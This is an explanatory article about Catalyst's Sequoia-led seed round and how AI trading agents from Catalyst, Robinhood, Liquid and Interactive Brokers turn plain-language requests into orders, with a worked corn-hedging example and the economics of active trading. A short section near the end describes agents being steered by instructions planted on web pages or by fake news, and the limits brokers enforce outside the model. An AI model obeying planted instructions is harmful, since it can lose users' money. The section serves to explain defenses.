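# Catalyst's $30 million seed round and AI trading agents for everyday investors

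## The funding round and what Catalyst has disclosed

Catalyst is a startup that builds AI agents to trade for everyday (retail) investors, private individuals who trade their own money. A user types what they want in ordinary language, and the software turns it into a trading strategy, which it carries out once the user accepts. Justin Zheng and Dylan Iskandar founded the company in 2025. On 8 October 2026, Fortune reported that Sequoia, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms, had led a $30 million investment in it. General Catalyst, a large venture firm that has invested in several other trading startups, is a different company.

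AI trading agents use a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage, so it can answer a request with a reply, a plan or computer code. The model by itself only produces text, but a trading agent connects it to a broker or an exchange, so that some of the text becomes orders to buy and sell.

Nearly everything public about Catalyst comes from one short item in a newsletter about deals, *Sequoia-backed Catalyst raises $30 million to build AI trading agents* (Garfinkle, 2026). It quotes only the two founders and a partner at the firm that led the investment, all of whom gain if Catalyst does well. That is normal for funding news, but it means that no outsider has yet described using the product or checked the company's figures.

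### The investors and the founders

Sequoia led the round, which usually means it negotiated the price and invested the most. Garfinkle names six other investors: Jump Trading, which trades its own money using mathematical models; Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange; Lux Capital, a venture firm; PeakXV, which was Sequoia's arm in India and South-East Asia until the two separated; Premji Invest, which manages the fortune of the Indian software billionaire Azim Premji; and AntiFund, the venture firm of the boxer Jake Paul and the entrepreneur Geoffrey Woo.

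Some of these backers also own all or part of places where people trade. In October 2025, Sequoia and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led an investment of more than $300 million in Kalshi, according to DL News' *Sequoia and a16z pile in as crypto firms raise $3.9bn in October*. Coinbase's venture arm has also backed Kalshi. Kalshi runs a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. For example, when a contract that pays $1 if a central bank cuts interest rates in March trades at 30 cents, traders are putting the chance of a cut at roughly 30 percent.

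Fortune (2025) reported that Jump's cryptocurrency arm co-led a $20 million round for Ostium, an exchange for perpetual futures. A perpetual future is a contract whose value follows the price of something else, such as gold, a share or bitcoin. Unlike an ordinary future, it has no end date, so a trader can hold it for as long as they keep enough money on deposit to cover possible losses.

People usually trade perpetual futures with leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money they put up. Their gain or loss, as a share of that money, is the price change multiplied by the leverage. Someone who puts up $1,000 at ten times leverage holds a $10,000 position. If the price rises 5 percent, they gain $500. If it falls 10 percent, they lose the full $1,000, though in practice the exchange closes the position a little before that point. Liquid, a trading app with a product similar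 to Catalyst's, offers up to 200 times leverage in some jurisdictions, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. At 200 times, a half-percent move against the trader is enough to lose all the money they put up.

Coinbase has invested in Catalyst and now competes with it. The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto* reports that Coinbase's own trading agent works inside ChatGPT and Claude, trades cryptocurrency and derivatives for the user, and can follow an investment idea the user describes. Coinbase plans to add shares and prediction markets. Catalyst has not disclosed where it sends its users' orders, and none of this shows that they go to Coinbase, Kalshi or Ostium.

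Catalyst's founders, Zheng, 25, and Iskandar, 21, met in 2019 at a conference run by the economist Tyler Cowen, where Zheng is "pretty sure" he lost money to Iskandar at poker. According to Garfinkle, Zheng took up the cryptocurrency Ethereum in middle school, built a biometrics startup in high school with backing from the venture firm Village Global, and in 2019 joined Worldcoin, Sam Altman's project to identify people by scanning their eyes. Iskandar published cybersecurity papers for the US Department of Defense while at school, and his father had to chaperone him around military bases.

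Older records fit these accounts, though they match the founders only by name, age and field. In BreakerMag's *Meet the Prize-Winning High Schooler Developing a Biometric Private Key* (2019), an 18-year-old Justin Zheng described a way to recover a lost cryptocurrency key. The original plan was to turn a fingerprint or a face directly into the key, but Zheng said this "probably won't work", since a fingerprint reads slightly differently every time. In his second design, several companies would each check the person's identity and release one piece of the key. The project had won a prize from Pioneer, an experimental fund for promising people, which later recorded that the project had turned into a "stock market for esports". NSHSS's *Dylan Iskandar*, a student society's profile of a 2021 scholarship winner, credits Iskandar with founding the top-ranked high school cybersecurity team in the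 United States and leading research at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

These are strong technical records for people of their age, but they include no job at a broker, a fund or a trading desk. George Robson, the Sequoia partner who speaks for the investment, does have financial experience. According to *George Robson*, a profile on Sequoia Capital's website, he worked at the bank Morgan Stanley and then built a product line at Revolut, the British finance app. The companies he looks after for Sequoia include Trade Republic, which Europeans use to buy funds, derivatives and cryptocurrency.

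### What the company promises

Zheng told Garfinkle that there are now so many kinds of financial asset that it is "too complex for any single human to comprehend the optimal path", but that AI can take it all in. Zheng also thinks no existing company really helps people "preserve and grow" their capital. Iskandar says people will "simply state an intent" and the agents will work out everything else. A human still has to accept before anything happens.

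If Zheng is right that the choices are too complex for any human, users cannot fully judge the proposed trades they approve. The approval step might still protect them from obvious mistakes, such as an order for ten times the amount they meant. Whether it protects them from a bad strategy depends on how well the software explains the trades it proposes, and Catalyst has not publicly shown any of those explanations.

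Robson's case for the investment is narrower than Zheng's, and easier to defend. Robson calls Catalyst's agents "a suit of armor as you navigate the financial world" and says the aim is to make every user more sophisticated. The user brings a thesis, and the agents show which instruments would give exposure to it, look for the cheapest way to trade them, and "execute exactly when that event happens". For example, if a user expected a drought to push up the price of wheat, the agents might compare a wheat future, shares in a grain company and a prediction market contract on the harvest, and buy the cheapest when a drought warning came out.

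In that description, the user reaches more markets, at lower cost and at the right moment, but could still lose money if their thesis about the drought was wrong. Zheng's talk of growing people's capital is a claim about results, which needs a different kind of evidence. If the agents trade at the instant an event happens, as in Robson's last step, the user must presumably have accepted the plan in advance, perhaps days earlier. Garfinkle does not report whether users accept a plan once or accept each order.

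Iskandar's most modest version of the promise is that "a farmer shouldn't need a hedge fund to be able to hedge." A hedge is a trade that offsets a risk the person already bears. A farmer who expects to harvest 10,000 bushels of wheat loses $10,000 if the price drops from $6 to $5 a bushel before the harvest. If the farmer has sold futures on the same amount at $6, the futures gain about $10,000, roughly offsetting the loss. If the price rises to $7 instead, the futures lose about what the crop gains. The farmer gives up a possible windfall for a predictable income, and doesn't need to forecast wheat prices better than anyone else. Hedging therefore seems the easiest of Catalyst's goals to justify, but the company hasn't reported doing anything close to it.

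Garfinkle was openly uneasy about the idea and could imagine "all sorts of ways" for it to go awry. Garfinkle sensed that markets are opening up and that ordinary investors can wield real power, but the rise of prediction markets and the normalization of crypto made it easy to picture people misusing a tool that trades on request. Zheng answered that Catalyst is "not here to build a casino" or a gambling app, and that it is building educational tools that explain the risks to each user personally. Zheng also said that investing safely could be "just as fun as sports gambling".

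It is strange for a company to invite that comparison while denying that it is building a casino. A charitable reading is that Zheng wants to compete with betting apps for people's attention and give them something better for their money. But much of the fun of sports betting comes from frequent wagers with quick results, and a sound savings plan has little of either. Marc Bhargava, an investor in the same field whose firm, General Catalyst, backs Liquid, has been blunter about the customers. He told Fortune that crypto speculators, day traders and commodities enthusiasts are all "chasing the same dopamine hit of doing well and having an edge".

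### How large the round is

A seed round is a startup's first or near-first sale of shares to outside investors. Unlike lenders, these investors profit only if somebody later pays more for their shares. The money gives the founders time to hire engineers, pay for computing and find out whether people want the product, often before it has earned anything. In return, the founders give up ownership when it is cheapest, which is why one founder quoted in Dowd's *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* called early shares "your most precious equity". Later rounds are named by letter, starting with Series A.

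$30 million is very large for a seed round. *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (Walker, 2026) covers software startups that keep their ownership records with Carta, a software company whose customers are mostly American firms. Over the six months to July 2026, the median seed round was $4.1 million, at a median valuation of $24.3 million. Catalyst's round was about seven times the size of the median seed round, twice the median Series A ($14.4 million), and larger than the median Series B ($25 million).

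Part of the gap has little to do with Catalyst. AI companies received more than 60 percent of the venture money that Carta recorded in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *State of Private Markets* (2026), and terms favored founders. Startups in fashionable fields with prominent backers also raise more from the start. In the data firm PitchBook's index of such deals, the median for the earliest rounds at the end of 2025 was 3.3 times the median for the whole venture market. Applying that multiple to Walker's median gives about $13.5 million. This is only a rough estimate because the two firms count different companies, but Catalyst's round would still be more than double that amount.

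Similar startups have mostly raised less:

- Liquid raised $18 million in April 2026 as an extension of its seed round. That brought its total to about $25.6 million, from backers that include AntiFund, according to The Block's *Liquid launches Co-Invest app*.
- Catena Labs, which builds tools that let AI agents make financial transactions safely, did reach $30 million, but only in its Series A of May 2026, a year after a first round of $18 million, Fortune (2026) reported. Its founder, Sean Neville, had already cofounded Circle, a giant of the digital-dollar business.
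- Vest lets selected traders use the company's own money to trade perpetual futures and takes a share of their profits. It raised $13 million, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *Portal Ventures-backed Vest raises $13 million to build a proprietary trading firm*, reported the day before the Catalyst news.
- KelAI, which automates investment research for hedge funds, raised $5 million, according to AlleyWatch's *KelAI Raises $5M to Build an Autonomous Research Engine for Hedge Funds* (2026).

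Experienced investors paid a great deal for an early stake in Catalyst, which is some evidence about the founders and the size of the market Sequoia hopes for. The investment is weak evidence that users will do well, because a trading company can become valuable while its customers lose money.

### The pilot and the missing facts

Catalyst's only reported result is from a pilot that, by the company's own count, generated "hundreds of millions in trading volume over a couple of weeks". Trading volume is the total value of everything bought and sold, whether or not anyone made a profit. The participants were what Garfinkle calls power traders, presumably people who trade often and in large amounts. The company is now letting people in from a waitlist and expects to open the product widely eventually.

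The pilot suggests that the software can place real orders at some scale and that keen traders were willing to use it. It shows very little about how someone like the farmer would fare with it. Power traders already know what a perpetual future is and can probably spot a foolish proposal before they accept it. Catalyst's pitch is aimed at everyday investors who can't, and the company has reported no trial with them.

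The rest of what an outsider would want to know is missing from the article:

- The valuation. If Catalyst sold 18 percent of itself, the median for seed rounds in Walker's figures, then $30 million implies a company worth about $167 million with the new money included. At 10 percent it would be $300 million. Startups often keep this number private, and Neville declined to give Catena's.
- The fees. Catalyst might charge a subscription, a cut of each trade or a share of profits, or it might take payments from the firms that receive its orders. Some of these would reward the company for making its users trade more. The question is a live one in this corner of finance: Grigera Naón describes firms that sell simulated trading accounts and make money whether their customers succeed or fail.
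- The instruments. Garfinkle mentions crypto and prediction markets as the background to the story, without reporting that Catalyst offers either. Nor is it clear whether users can trade with leverage, which would affect their risk more than almost anything else on this list.
- The number of users, in the pilot or on the waitlist. Liquid reports more than $3 billion in volume from roughly 40,000 users, which comes to about $75,000 each. Horizon Trade, which also turns trading ideas into automated strategies, announced a waitlist of more than 23,000, according to FinTech Global's *Horizon Trade launches AI platform for systematic trading*. For Catalyst nobody outside can do even this simple division.
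- The users' profits or losses. A couple of weeks would be too short to prove much either way, but the company has released no figure at all.
- The regulatory status. Liquid has at least taken a public position, which is that recent guidance from US regulators means it need not register as a broker or an exchange, The Block reported. Catalyst's view of its own duties is unknown.

No company website, Sequoia announcement or later news report that fills any of these gaps had surfaced by early December 2026. Robson's Sequoia Capital profile did not list Catalyst on 4 September, but that was a month before the news broke, so the omission may mean nothing. Some of the answers are probably already in Catalyst's terms of service. People are coming off the waitlist, and the terms for a product that trades with their money would normally state its fees, what it can trade and who is legally responsible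 for the orders.

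## How a plain-language request becomes a trade

Catalyst has not published how its agents work, but some of its competitors have described theirs, at least in outline. Their documentation is the best guide to how Catalyst's agents probably work. The most useful comes from Robinhood (an American broker with roughly 29 million customers), its rival Interactive Brokers, and Liquid.

In these products, the language model can reach the market only through tools, which are small programs that each do one job. To use a tool, the model writes a short message with the tool's name and the details of the request. Ordinary software reads the message, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools in an early version that handled only shares. They let an agent find a company's ticker symbol, fetch prices, check whether customers can trade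 a share, and simulate, place or cancel an order. Robinhood and Interactive Brokers both connect their tools to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

A sensible design uses the model to interpret requests and propose trades, and leaves arithmetic and limits to ordinary software. A model can handle a vague request, but it may produce different answers to the same question on different days, and a false number in its output can read as fluently as a true one. Ordinary software behaves consistently but catches only the mistakes someone wrote a rule for.

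The farmer Iskandar mentioned is a good test case because a simple hedge has a right answer. Suppose the farmer types, "I'll have about 20,000 bushels of corn to sell in October. Protect me if the price falls." Each corn futures contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the farmer should sell four December contracts, which in this example trade at $4.50 a bushel.

If corn is at $4.00 at harvest, the crop brings $80,000 and the futures gain $10,000. If corn is at $5.00, the crop brings $100,000 and the futures lose $10,000. Either way the farmer ends up with $90,000 before costs. (In practice the local price for corn differs a little from the futures price, and the hedge doesn't cover changes in that gap.)

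Few of the documented agents could place this trade today. Finder, a comparison site, noted in mid-November 2026 that Robinhood's agents could not trade futures, and directed readers who wanted to trade them to Webull, another broker. But the steps are much the same whatever the agent trades.

### Reading the request and asking for what is missing

The model first has to identify the asset, amount, date and aim from the farmer's sentence. Whether to buy or sell is probably the easiest thing to get wrong, because many people who mention corn to a trading app want to buy some, whereas the farmer already has corn and needs to sell. Ordinary software can't catch this mistake by inspecting the order, since an order to buy four contracts is as valid as an order to sell four. But it can show the farmer's total income, including the crop, at several corn prices. With the right order, the total is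 $90,000 at both $4.00 and $5.00. With the direction reversed, it is $70,000 at $4.00 and $110,000 at $5.00, and someone who asked for protection should notice that something is wrong.

The agent should then ask about whatever the request leaves out, most importantly how sure the farmer is of the harvest. If a drought cuts the crop to 12,000 bushels and pushes corn to $5.00, the crop brings $60,000, but the futures still lose $10,000, leaving the farmer with $50,000. A cautious farmer might hedge only half the expected crop. The agent also needs to know how much spare cash the farmer has, which matters once the position is open.

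Software can help by stopping until the user fills in every required answer. Without that check, a model can guess a missing detail and present it the same way as the details the user supplied, which makes a wrong guess hard to see. Labeling every assumption would make these errors easier to spot.

Some requests are fairly specific. One example in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is an instruction to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2 percent or more in a day. Even that sets no limit on the total, so a long slump could use up the whole account. Other requests leave most of the details unspecified. On Product Hunt, a site where startups present new products, a user asked whether Liquid's agent would respond to "buy some ETH when it dips" (ETH is the Ethereum network's currency) by asking for details, setting up a conditional order, or waiting. Liquid answered, "It is for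 explicit confirmation." So the user gets a chance to refuse, but Liquid didn't say how the agent decides what "some" and "dips" mean.

### Choosing the instrument, the size and the exit

Instead of using futures, the farmer could hedge the corn by buying a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a set price. If a put at $4.50 costs 20 cents a bushel (an invented figure), the farmer pays $4,000 up front and ends up with $86,000 if corn falls to $4.00 or $96,000 if it rises to $5.00, without having to put up more cash in between. Some farmers would prefer this to futures and some wouldn't, so a good agent would show both.

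If the farmer chooses futures, the agent has to pick a contract month. The contract's symbol shows the month as a single letter, N for July and Z for December, which is easy to misread. Software should look up the contract's size and last trading day in the exchange's list, and reject any contract that expires before the harvest.

Ordinary software should calculate the number of contracts, which is a simple division. An agent that confused bushels with contracts would try to sell 20,000 contracts, worth $450 million, and a broker would surely refuse. A smaller mistake is more dangerous because the order might go through. If the model wrongly uses 1,000 bushels as the contract size, it will propose selling 20 contracts, and the broker might accept the order if the farmer has enough money in the account.

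Checking a trade's size against the account can also mislead. According to AI Agent Store's *Liquid Co-Invest*, a third-party listing, users of Liquid's agent can size positions against their live portfolio. That makes sense for a speculator, but the farmer's corn doesn't appear in a brokerage account, so a correct hedge looks like a large bet on falling prices when judged by the account alone.

Exit rules have the same problem. Traders often set a stop-loss, which closes a position after a certain loss, and a take-profit, which closes it after a certain gain. An agent that added a stop-loss by default could ruin the hedge. With a stop at $4.75, a brief price rise in July would close the futures at a loss of $5,000 and leave the crop unprotected. If corn then fell to $4.00, the farmer would end up with $75,000, less than with no hedge. The right exit is to buy the futures back when the farmer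 sells the corn.

### Estimating the cost and showing the order

The visible costs of this trade are small. If the broker charges $3 a contract each way, and the farmer gets a price a quarter of a cent worse than quoted on both trades, the total is $124. The model may also cost something. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood charges the standard rate for the text its models process, though the cheapest model is free until the end of the year. The company's executives expect the cost of most transactions to be negligible.

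Cash is the larger issue because the farmer must put up a deposit, called margin, to sell futures, and the exchange then settles gains and losses every day. Each cent that corn rises takes $200 out of the farmer's account. A rise from $4.50 to $5.00 takes $10,000, possibly months before there is any corn to sell. An estimate that covered only fees, however accurate, would omit these payments, which are what the farmer most needs to know about.

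The next step is approval. Robinhood's simulation tool returns warnings before an order is placed. Liquid's approval card, according to AI Agent Store, shows the symbol, direction, size, leverage and reason for the trade. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* suggests that customers ask to see the account, side, quantity, order type, limit price, estimated value and available cash. These lists are decent for someone buying shares, but the farmer would also need the contract's end date in plain words, the size in bushels, and the cash required if the price rose 50 cents. Researchers have run experiments to test whether people read such cards before they tap.

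Once the farmer accepts, the software should send exactly the order shown on the card. If the model rewrites the order after approval, the new version may differ from the one the farmer approved. Approval should also lapse if the price moves far before the order is sent.

### Sending the order and watching the position

Ordinary software places orders routinely, but agents add a new way to get it wrong. Suppose the agent sends the order, the connection drops before the broker replies, and the model tries again. The farmer may then have sold eight contracts, twice the crop. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number so the broker can reject a repeat. The broker may also fill only part of an order, such as two of the four contracts. The agent or the farmer can catch either problem by checking the account's order history before doing anything else.

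After that, somebody has to watch the position until harvest. Interactive Brokers suggests customers ask for a warning if their margin cushion, the spare money above the required deposit, falls below 20 percent. A fixed alert in ordinary software would do this more reliably than a model that has to keep checking the account.

Even a correct order can fail as a hedge if nobody has planned for demands for cash, because the broker will close the futures if the farmer can't meet one. Say corn rises to $5.00 in August, the broker closes the position at a loss of $10,000, and corn then drops to $4.00 by harvest. The farmer ends up with $70,000, the same as if the agent had bought futures instead of selling them.

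The farmer's total income under different orders, before costs, would be:

| What the agent does | Corn at $4.00 at harvest | Corn at $5.00 at harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Sells four December contracts (correct) | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Buys four instead | $70,000 | $110,000 |
| Sells 20 | $130,000 | $50,000 |
| Sells only one | $82,500 | $97,500 |
| Sells four July contracts, which end with corn at $4.50 | $80,000 | $100,000 |

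Buying instead of selling doubles the farmer's original risk. Selling 20 contracts reverses it, so the farmer now needs the price of corn to fall and would have to put up $50,000 in cash before harvest if it rose to $5.00. The July contracts protect the farmer only until July. If corn were at $5.00 then and fell to $4.00 by October, the farmer would lose money on both the futures and the crop. A seller who holds the July contracts to the end may also have to deliver corn before it can be harvested.

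Some of these mistakes make money, so a good result doesn't show that the agent understood the request. For example, an agent that sold 20 contracts before a fall in price would make the farmer $130,000.

### Robinhood's two agent products

Robinhood (2026) launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026. Customers connect their own agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to Robinhood and put money into a separate account. The agent can trade only in that account, though it can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's other accounts. It can place orders without the customer approving each one. Robinhood promised previews of orders "when appropriate", a notification after every trade and a button to disconnect the agent. Agents could trade only shares at first, but Robinhood has since added options and crypto.

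A customer can ask an outside agent to show every order before placing it, but that instruction is a weaker safeguard than an approval requirement built into the broker's own software. According to Finder, Robinhood was still rolling out an approval setting for outside agents as of mid-November, and not all customers had it.

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which needs no outside software. The customer names an agent inside the app, opens a separate account for it and chooses a model. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the options were two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and a request could be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. By default, they must approve trades before the agent makes them, but they can turn this step off, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*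 (2026) reports.

Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, around the clock. For example, the agent could check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. In late October, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* still listed Loops as "coming soon".

Adoption has been quick, from a small base. In July, about six weeks after the launch, The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents. By late September, Robinhood counted over 150,000 customers with such accounts. Finder later gave Robinhood's figure as about 200,000 customers, who had traded more than $1.6 billion in total. Those 200,000 are around 0.7 percent of Robinhood's customers. Chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that the accounts held more than $250 million by 27 October, according to 金融界's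 Chinese transcript of the call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Tenev also said that usage and trading were accelerating, but on these figures customers opened new accounts fastest in the first six weeks.

The average account is small, at roughly $1,250 to $1,700 ($250 million divided among 150,000 to 200,000 customers). This fits a Robinhood executive's comment to The Information that customers mostly use the accounts to experiment. Some appear to use their agents mainly for research. Others compare an agent's performance with their own, or set several agents against each other. Robinhood is adding data subscriptions for its agents, many at $10 a month, or $120 a year, which is 7 to 10 percent of the average account.

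Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, a widely repeated figure. Roberts describes the agents as "transacting" that often, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool. If every use were a trade, the $1.6 billion total would imply an average trade of about 30 cents.

### Liquid's Co-Invest

Liquid started in 2025 as an app that brought together perpetual futures from several exchanges, Fortune reported. Its agent product, Co-Invest, came out on 26 May 2026, the day before Robinhood's. Users can deposit money, ask about a market, set a stop-loss or take-profit, and trade without leaving ChatGPT or Claude. Co-Invest covers more than 500 markets, including crypto, shares, currencies and bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Liquid runs the accounts and carries out the orders, according to Finance Magnates.

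Franklyn Wang, Liquid's founder, told The Block that Co-Invest never trades by itself, because the user has to tap a confirmation screen. He also said that Liquid relies on ChatGPT "for the writing" and supplies its own information, such as news headlines and data on other traders' positions. That should reduce invented prices and stale facts, though it can't stop a model from drawing a bad conclusion from good data. Wang called language models "kind of unpredictable" and acknowledged that they may still give incorrect output.

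In the same interview, Wang argued that established brokers have little reason to work well inside ChatGPT, because they want customers to stay in their own apps. Robinhood opened its share trading to outside agents a day later, so the argument was at least overstated.

Liquid's customers seem to trade much more than Robinhood's agent users. Liquid's newer totals for its whole platform, given on Product Hunt, come to about $80,000 in volume per user, while Robinhood's agent accounts had traded about $8,000 per customer. The comparison is rough because Liquid's figure covers a longer period and includes trades made without an agent, and because leverage inflates volume. Still, Liquid's users clearly trade heavily despite the mandatory tap on a screen.

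### How Catalyst's description compares

| Product | Who supplies the agent | Approval of each order | What the agent can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | The customer | Not required | Shares, options, crypto |
| Robinhood Agents | Robinhood, with a choice of models | On by default, but optional | Shares, options, crypto |
| Liquid Co-Invest | Liquid, inside ChatGPT or Claude | Always required | Crypto, shares, currencies, prediction markets and more |
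| Catalyst | Catalyst | User must accept, but perhaps only the plan | Not disclosed |

According to Garfinkle, Catalyst promises that users state an intent and the agents work out the rest. The closest product to this is Robinhood Agents. Both companies supply the agent, and by default a human accepts the trade. The basic idea no longer sets Catalyst apart, because Robinhood announced it to 29 million customers nine days before the news of Catalyst's funding.

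Catalyst could still differ in the range of instruments its agents trade. Robson describes agents that compare many instruments and pick the cheapest, while Robinhood's agents have fewer to choose from because they can't trade futures or prediction markets. A wider range would also suit the farmer better, but the software could make more mistakes because each kind of contract has its own size, end date and rules about cash.

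Robson's idea of trading the instant an event happens seems to require users to approve trades in advance, since a trade triggered at three in the morning would otherwise wait until they woke up. The agent would then act on prices and news that the farmer hasn't seen. Robinhood will face the same choice with Loops, where customers can switch approvals off. Catalyst hasn't said whether its users can do that.

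### Misleading text and the limits that contain it

Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as news, social media posts and company reports. A model takes in this material in the same form as the user's request and has no fully reliable way to tell information from instructions. Someone may be able to steer an agent by planting instructions on a web page it reads. Even without instructions, a fake report of a ruined harvest might lead the farmer's agent to buy back the futures just before the price falls. Finder cites an academic review that found, in research on trading agents, models that make things up and models that act on manipulated or unverified data.

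Better models may fall for this less often, but a careful broker would assume it will sometimes happen and limit what a misled agent can do. The most dependable limits are enforced outside the model, where misleading text can't change them. Robinhood's separate account is one such limit. Interactive Brokers goes further in its Autonomous Trading mode, which lets an agent trade without approval of each order. The agent gets a fixed amount of cash and can trade only shares and options on them, without borrowing or short selling (selling shares one doesn't own). The broker also slows down the agent's orders. Before customers can use this mode, they must make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, approving each one themselves.

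Customers can also withhold tools from an agent. *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026) shows a settings screen in Claude where Interactive Brokers customers can allow or block each kind of access to their account data. An agent without a tool for placing orders can't lose a customer's money on its own, whatever it reads.

A small software project for trading through Robinhood has some well-designed safeguards. In FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, live orders are off unless the user turns them on, and no order can exceed $25 by default. If the user enters an invalid value for the cap, the software goes back to $25 instead of removing the limit. A cap on each order does little by itself, though, if an agent can place a hundred orders.

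These limits leave gaps. A separate account protects the customer's other money but not their privacy, since an outside agent on Robinhood can still read everything else. At Interactive Brokers, orders already in the market stay there after the customer revokes an agent's access. The company warns that an agent using its website through a browser, as a person would, has full control of the account with none of these limits. Robinhood cautions that automated strategies can be hard to stop in real time, and it makes the customer responsible for any losses.

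The strictest of these limits would also rule out the farmer's hedge. An agent that can spend only the cash in its account, without borrowing or short selling, cannot lose more than that cash. Futures losses can exceed the deposit, which is presumably why Interactive Brokers excludes futures from its autonomous mode.

A farmer's agent would need a limit that fits the crop. It could sell at most four December corn futures contracts and buy only to close them. Ordinary software could easily enforce this limit, which would block every wrong order in the table except the one that was too small. But the farmer would have to set the limit, or at least check it, because if the model wrote it from its own reading of the request, any misunderstanding would end up in the limit too.

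## Why trading is hard to profit from, and who earns from it

An agent can lose money even if it places every order exactly as its user meant. Every trade has someone on the other side, and a trader can do better than the market only if other traders do worse.

### The arithmetic of active trading

In 1991 the Nobel-winning economist William Sharpe explained this with arithmetic. He called investors passive if they hold everything in a market in proportion to its value, as an index fund does, and active if they do anything else. If the market returns 8 percent in a year, passive investors earn 8 percent before costs. The two groups together own the whole market, so active investors must also average 8 percent before costs. If passive investing costs 0.1 percent a year and active investing costs 1 percent, passive investors keep 7.9 percent and active investors keep 7 percent on average.

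This argument holds however skilled active investors are. If they all got a better AI agent, they would still average the market's return before costs. Some can beat that return, but only if others fall short of it by as much.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, identifies a hidden assumption that passive investors never need to trade. In reality, index funds have to trade when companies issue or buy back shares and when indexes add or drop companies, often at worse prices than active investors get. For example, newly listed shares in the United States have on average sold for 10 to 20 percent too little at first. Pedersen estimates that this gives informed buyers an advantage of about 0.18 percent of the market's value a year. Changes to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, cost investors who track it at least another 0.21 to 0.28 percent.

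These gains are small and go mostly to investors who can buy new shares at the offer price or trade ahead of an index change. An everyday investor with a $1,500 account can rarely buy at the offer price and would compete with professionals in trading ahead of index changes. Pedersen, a principal at AQR, which sells active management, still considers low-cost index funds extremely useful for individuals.

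Sharpe's definition of "active" also groups hedge funds with farmers who hedge and people who follow tips. Professionals as a group can beat the market if the others trail it. Pedersen cites research in which managers working for large institutions beat their benchmarks by 0.42 percent a year after fees. The mutual funds that ordinary people buy did worse, because their fees equaled or exceeded what the managers gained. Some active traders do win, but that doesn't explain why Catalyst's users would be among them.

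### Why there is anything left to find

If every active investor gave up, nobody would check whether prices made sense. Eleven years before Sharpe's article, Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that prices can't reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting anything new. A single person who did the research could then profit handsomely. The market settles in between, where prices are just wrong enough for the people who correct them to earn back what they spend on research.

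In their model, traders can pay a cost, *c*, to learn part of what an asset will return. Those who don't pay see only the price. When some traders pay and others don't, the two choices must be equally attractive, which happens when:

uncertainty of those who see only the price ÷ uncertainty of those who paid = e^(*ac*)

Here uncertainty is the standard deviation of the asset's return, and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *a* times *c* is 0.1, people who see only the price face about 10.5 percent more uncertainty than people who did the research. If the research becomes ten times cheaper, the difference shrinks to about 1 percent, because the price already reflects more of what the research would find.

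This result counts against the idea that AI will help everyone beat the market. A language model makes it easier to read a company's accounts, but every trader can use one. The first people to do so may profit. After that, reading public documents should earn roughly what it costs, and to earn more, an agent would need information or skill that other traders can't easily buy. The same result favors passive investors, who benefit from everyone else's research without paying for it.

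### Contracts in which one side's gain is the other's loss

Shares are fairly forgiving to trade because companies earn profits and shareholders as a group usually gain over long periods. Perpetual futures and prediction markets, by contrast, only move money between contract holders, minus fees.

Suppose a prediction market contract pays $1 if a drought occurs. One person buys "yes" for 30 cents and another buys "no" for 70 cents. If the drought comes, the "yes" buyer gains 70 cents and the "no" buyer loses 70 cents. If it doesn't, the "yes" buyer loses 30 cents and the "no" buyer gains 30 cents. If each also pays a 1-cent fee, together they lose 2 cents either way.

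A perpetual future works the same way. For everyone who gains when the price rises, someone else loses the same amount. Traders on one side also make regular payments to those on the other to keep the contract's price close to the asset's, but these payments only move money between traders. The average trader in perpetual futures can therefore expect to lose the amount they pay in fees, while someone who holds a broad share fund can expect to gain over the long run without any skill.

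Such contracts can still be useful, because people also trade for reasons other than profiting from each other's mistakes. Grossman and Stiglitz note that people trade because they start out owning different things or because some dislike risk more than others. Owning 20,000 bushels of corn is enough reason for the farmer in the earlier example to trade.

Suppose corn is equally likely to be worth $4.00 or $5.00 at harvest, so the crop will bring $80,000 or $100,000. The farmer can sell futures at $4.45, which is 5 cents below the average outcome. The hedge loses $1,000 on average, plus $124 in trading costs, but leaves the farmer with $88,876 at either price. If the farmer needs $85,000 to repay a loan and keep the farm, that is a very good deal. The speculator who buys the futures earns $1,000 on average for taking on the risk, so both sides can benefit.

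A hedge like this can be worthwhile even if the futures don't make money, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down.

### What an agent could improve without beating anyone

Several of the benefits Catalyst describes don't require its users to outsmart other traders:

| What the agent might do | What that requires |
|---|---|
| Lower costs | Comparing fees and prices across brokers and instruments, and advising against unnecessary trades |
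| Prevent mistakes | Reliable checks on direction, size and dates |
| Spread money across more assets | A view of everything the user owns, and cheap funds to choose from |
| Arrange a hedge | Knowledge of the user's risks outside the account, and access to futures or options |
| Beat other traders | Information, speed or skill that the other side lacks, worth more than the cost of trading on it |

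Every user could have lower costs and fewer mistakes at the same time, but they can't all beat each other.

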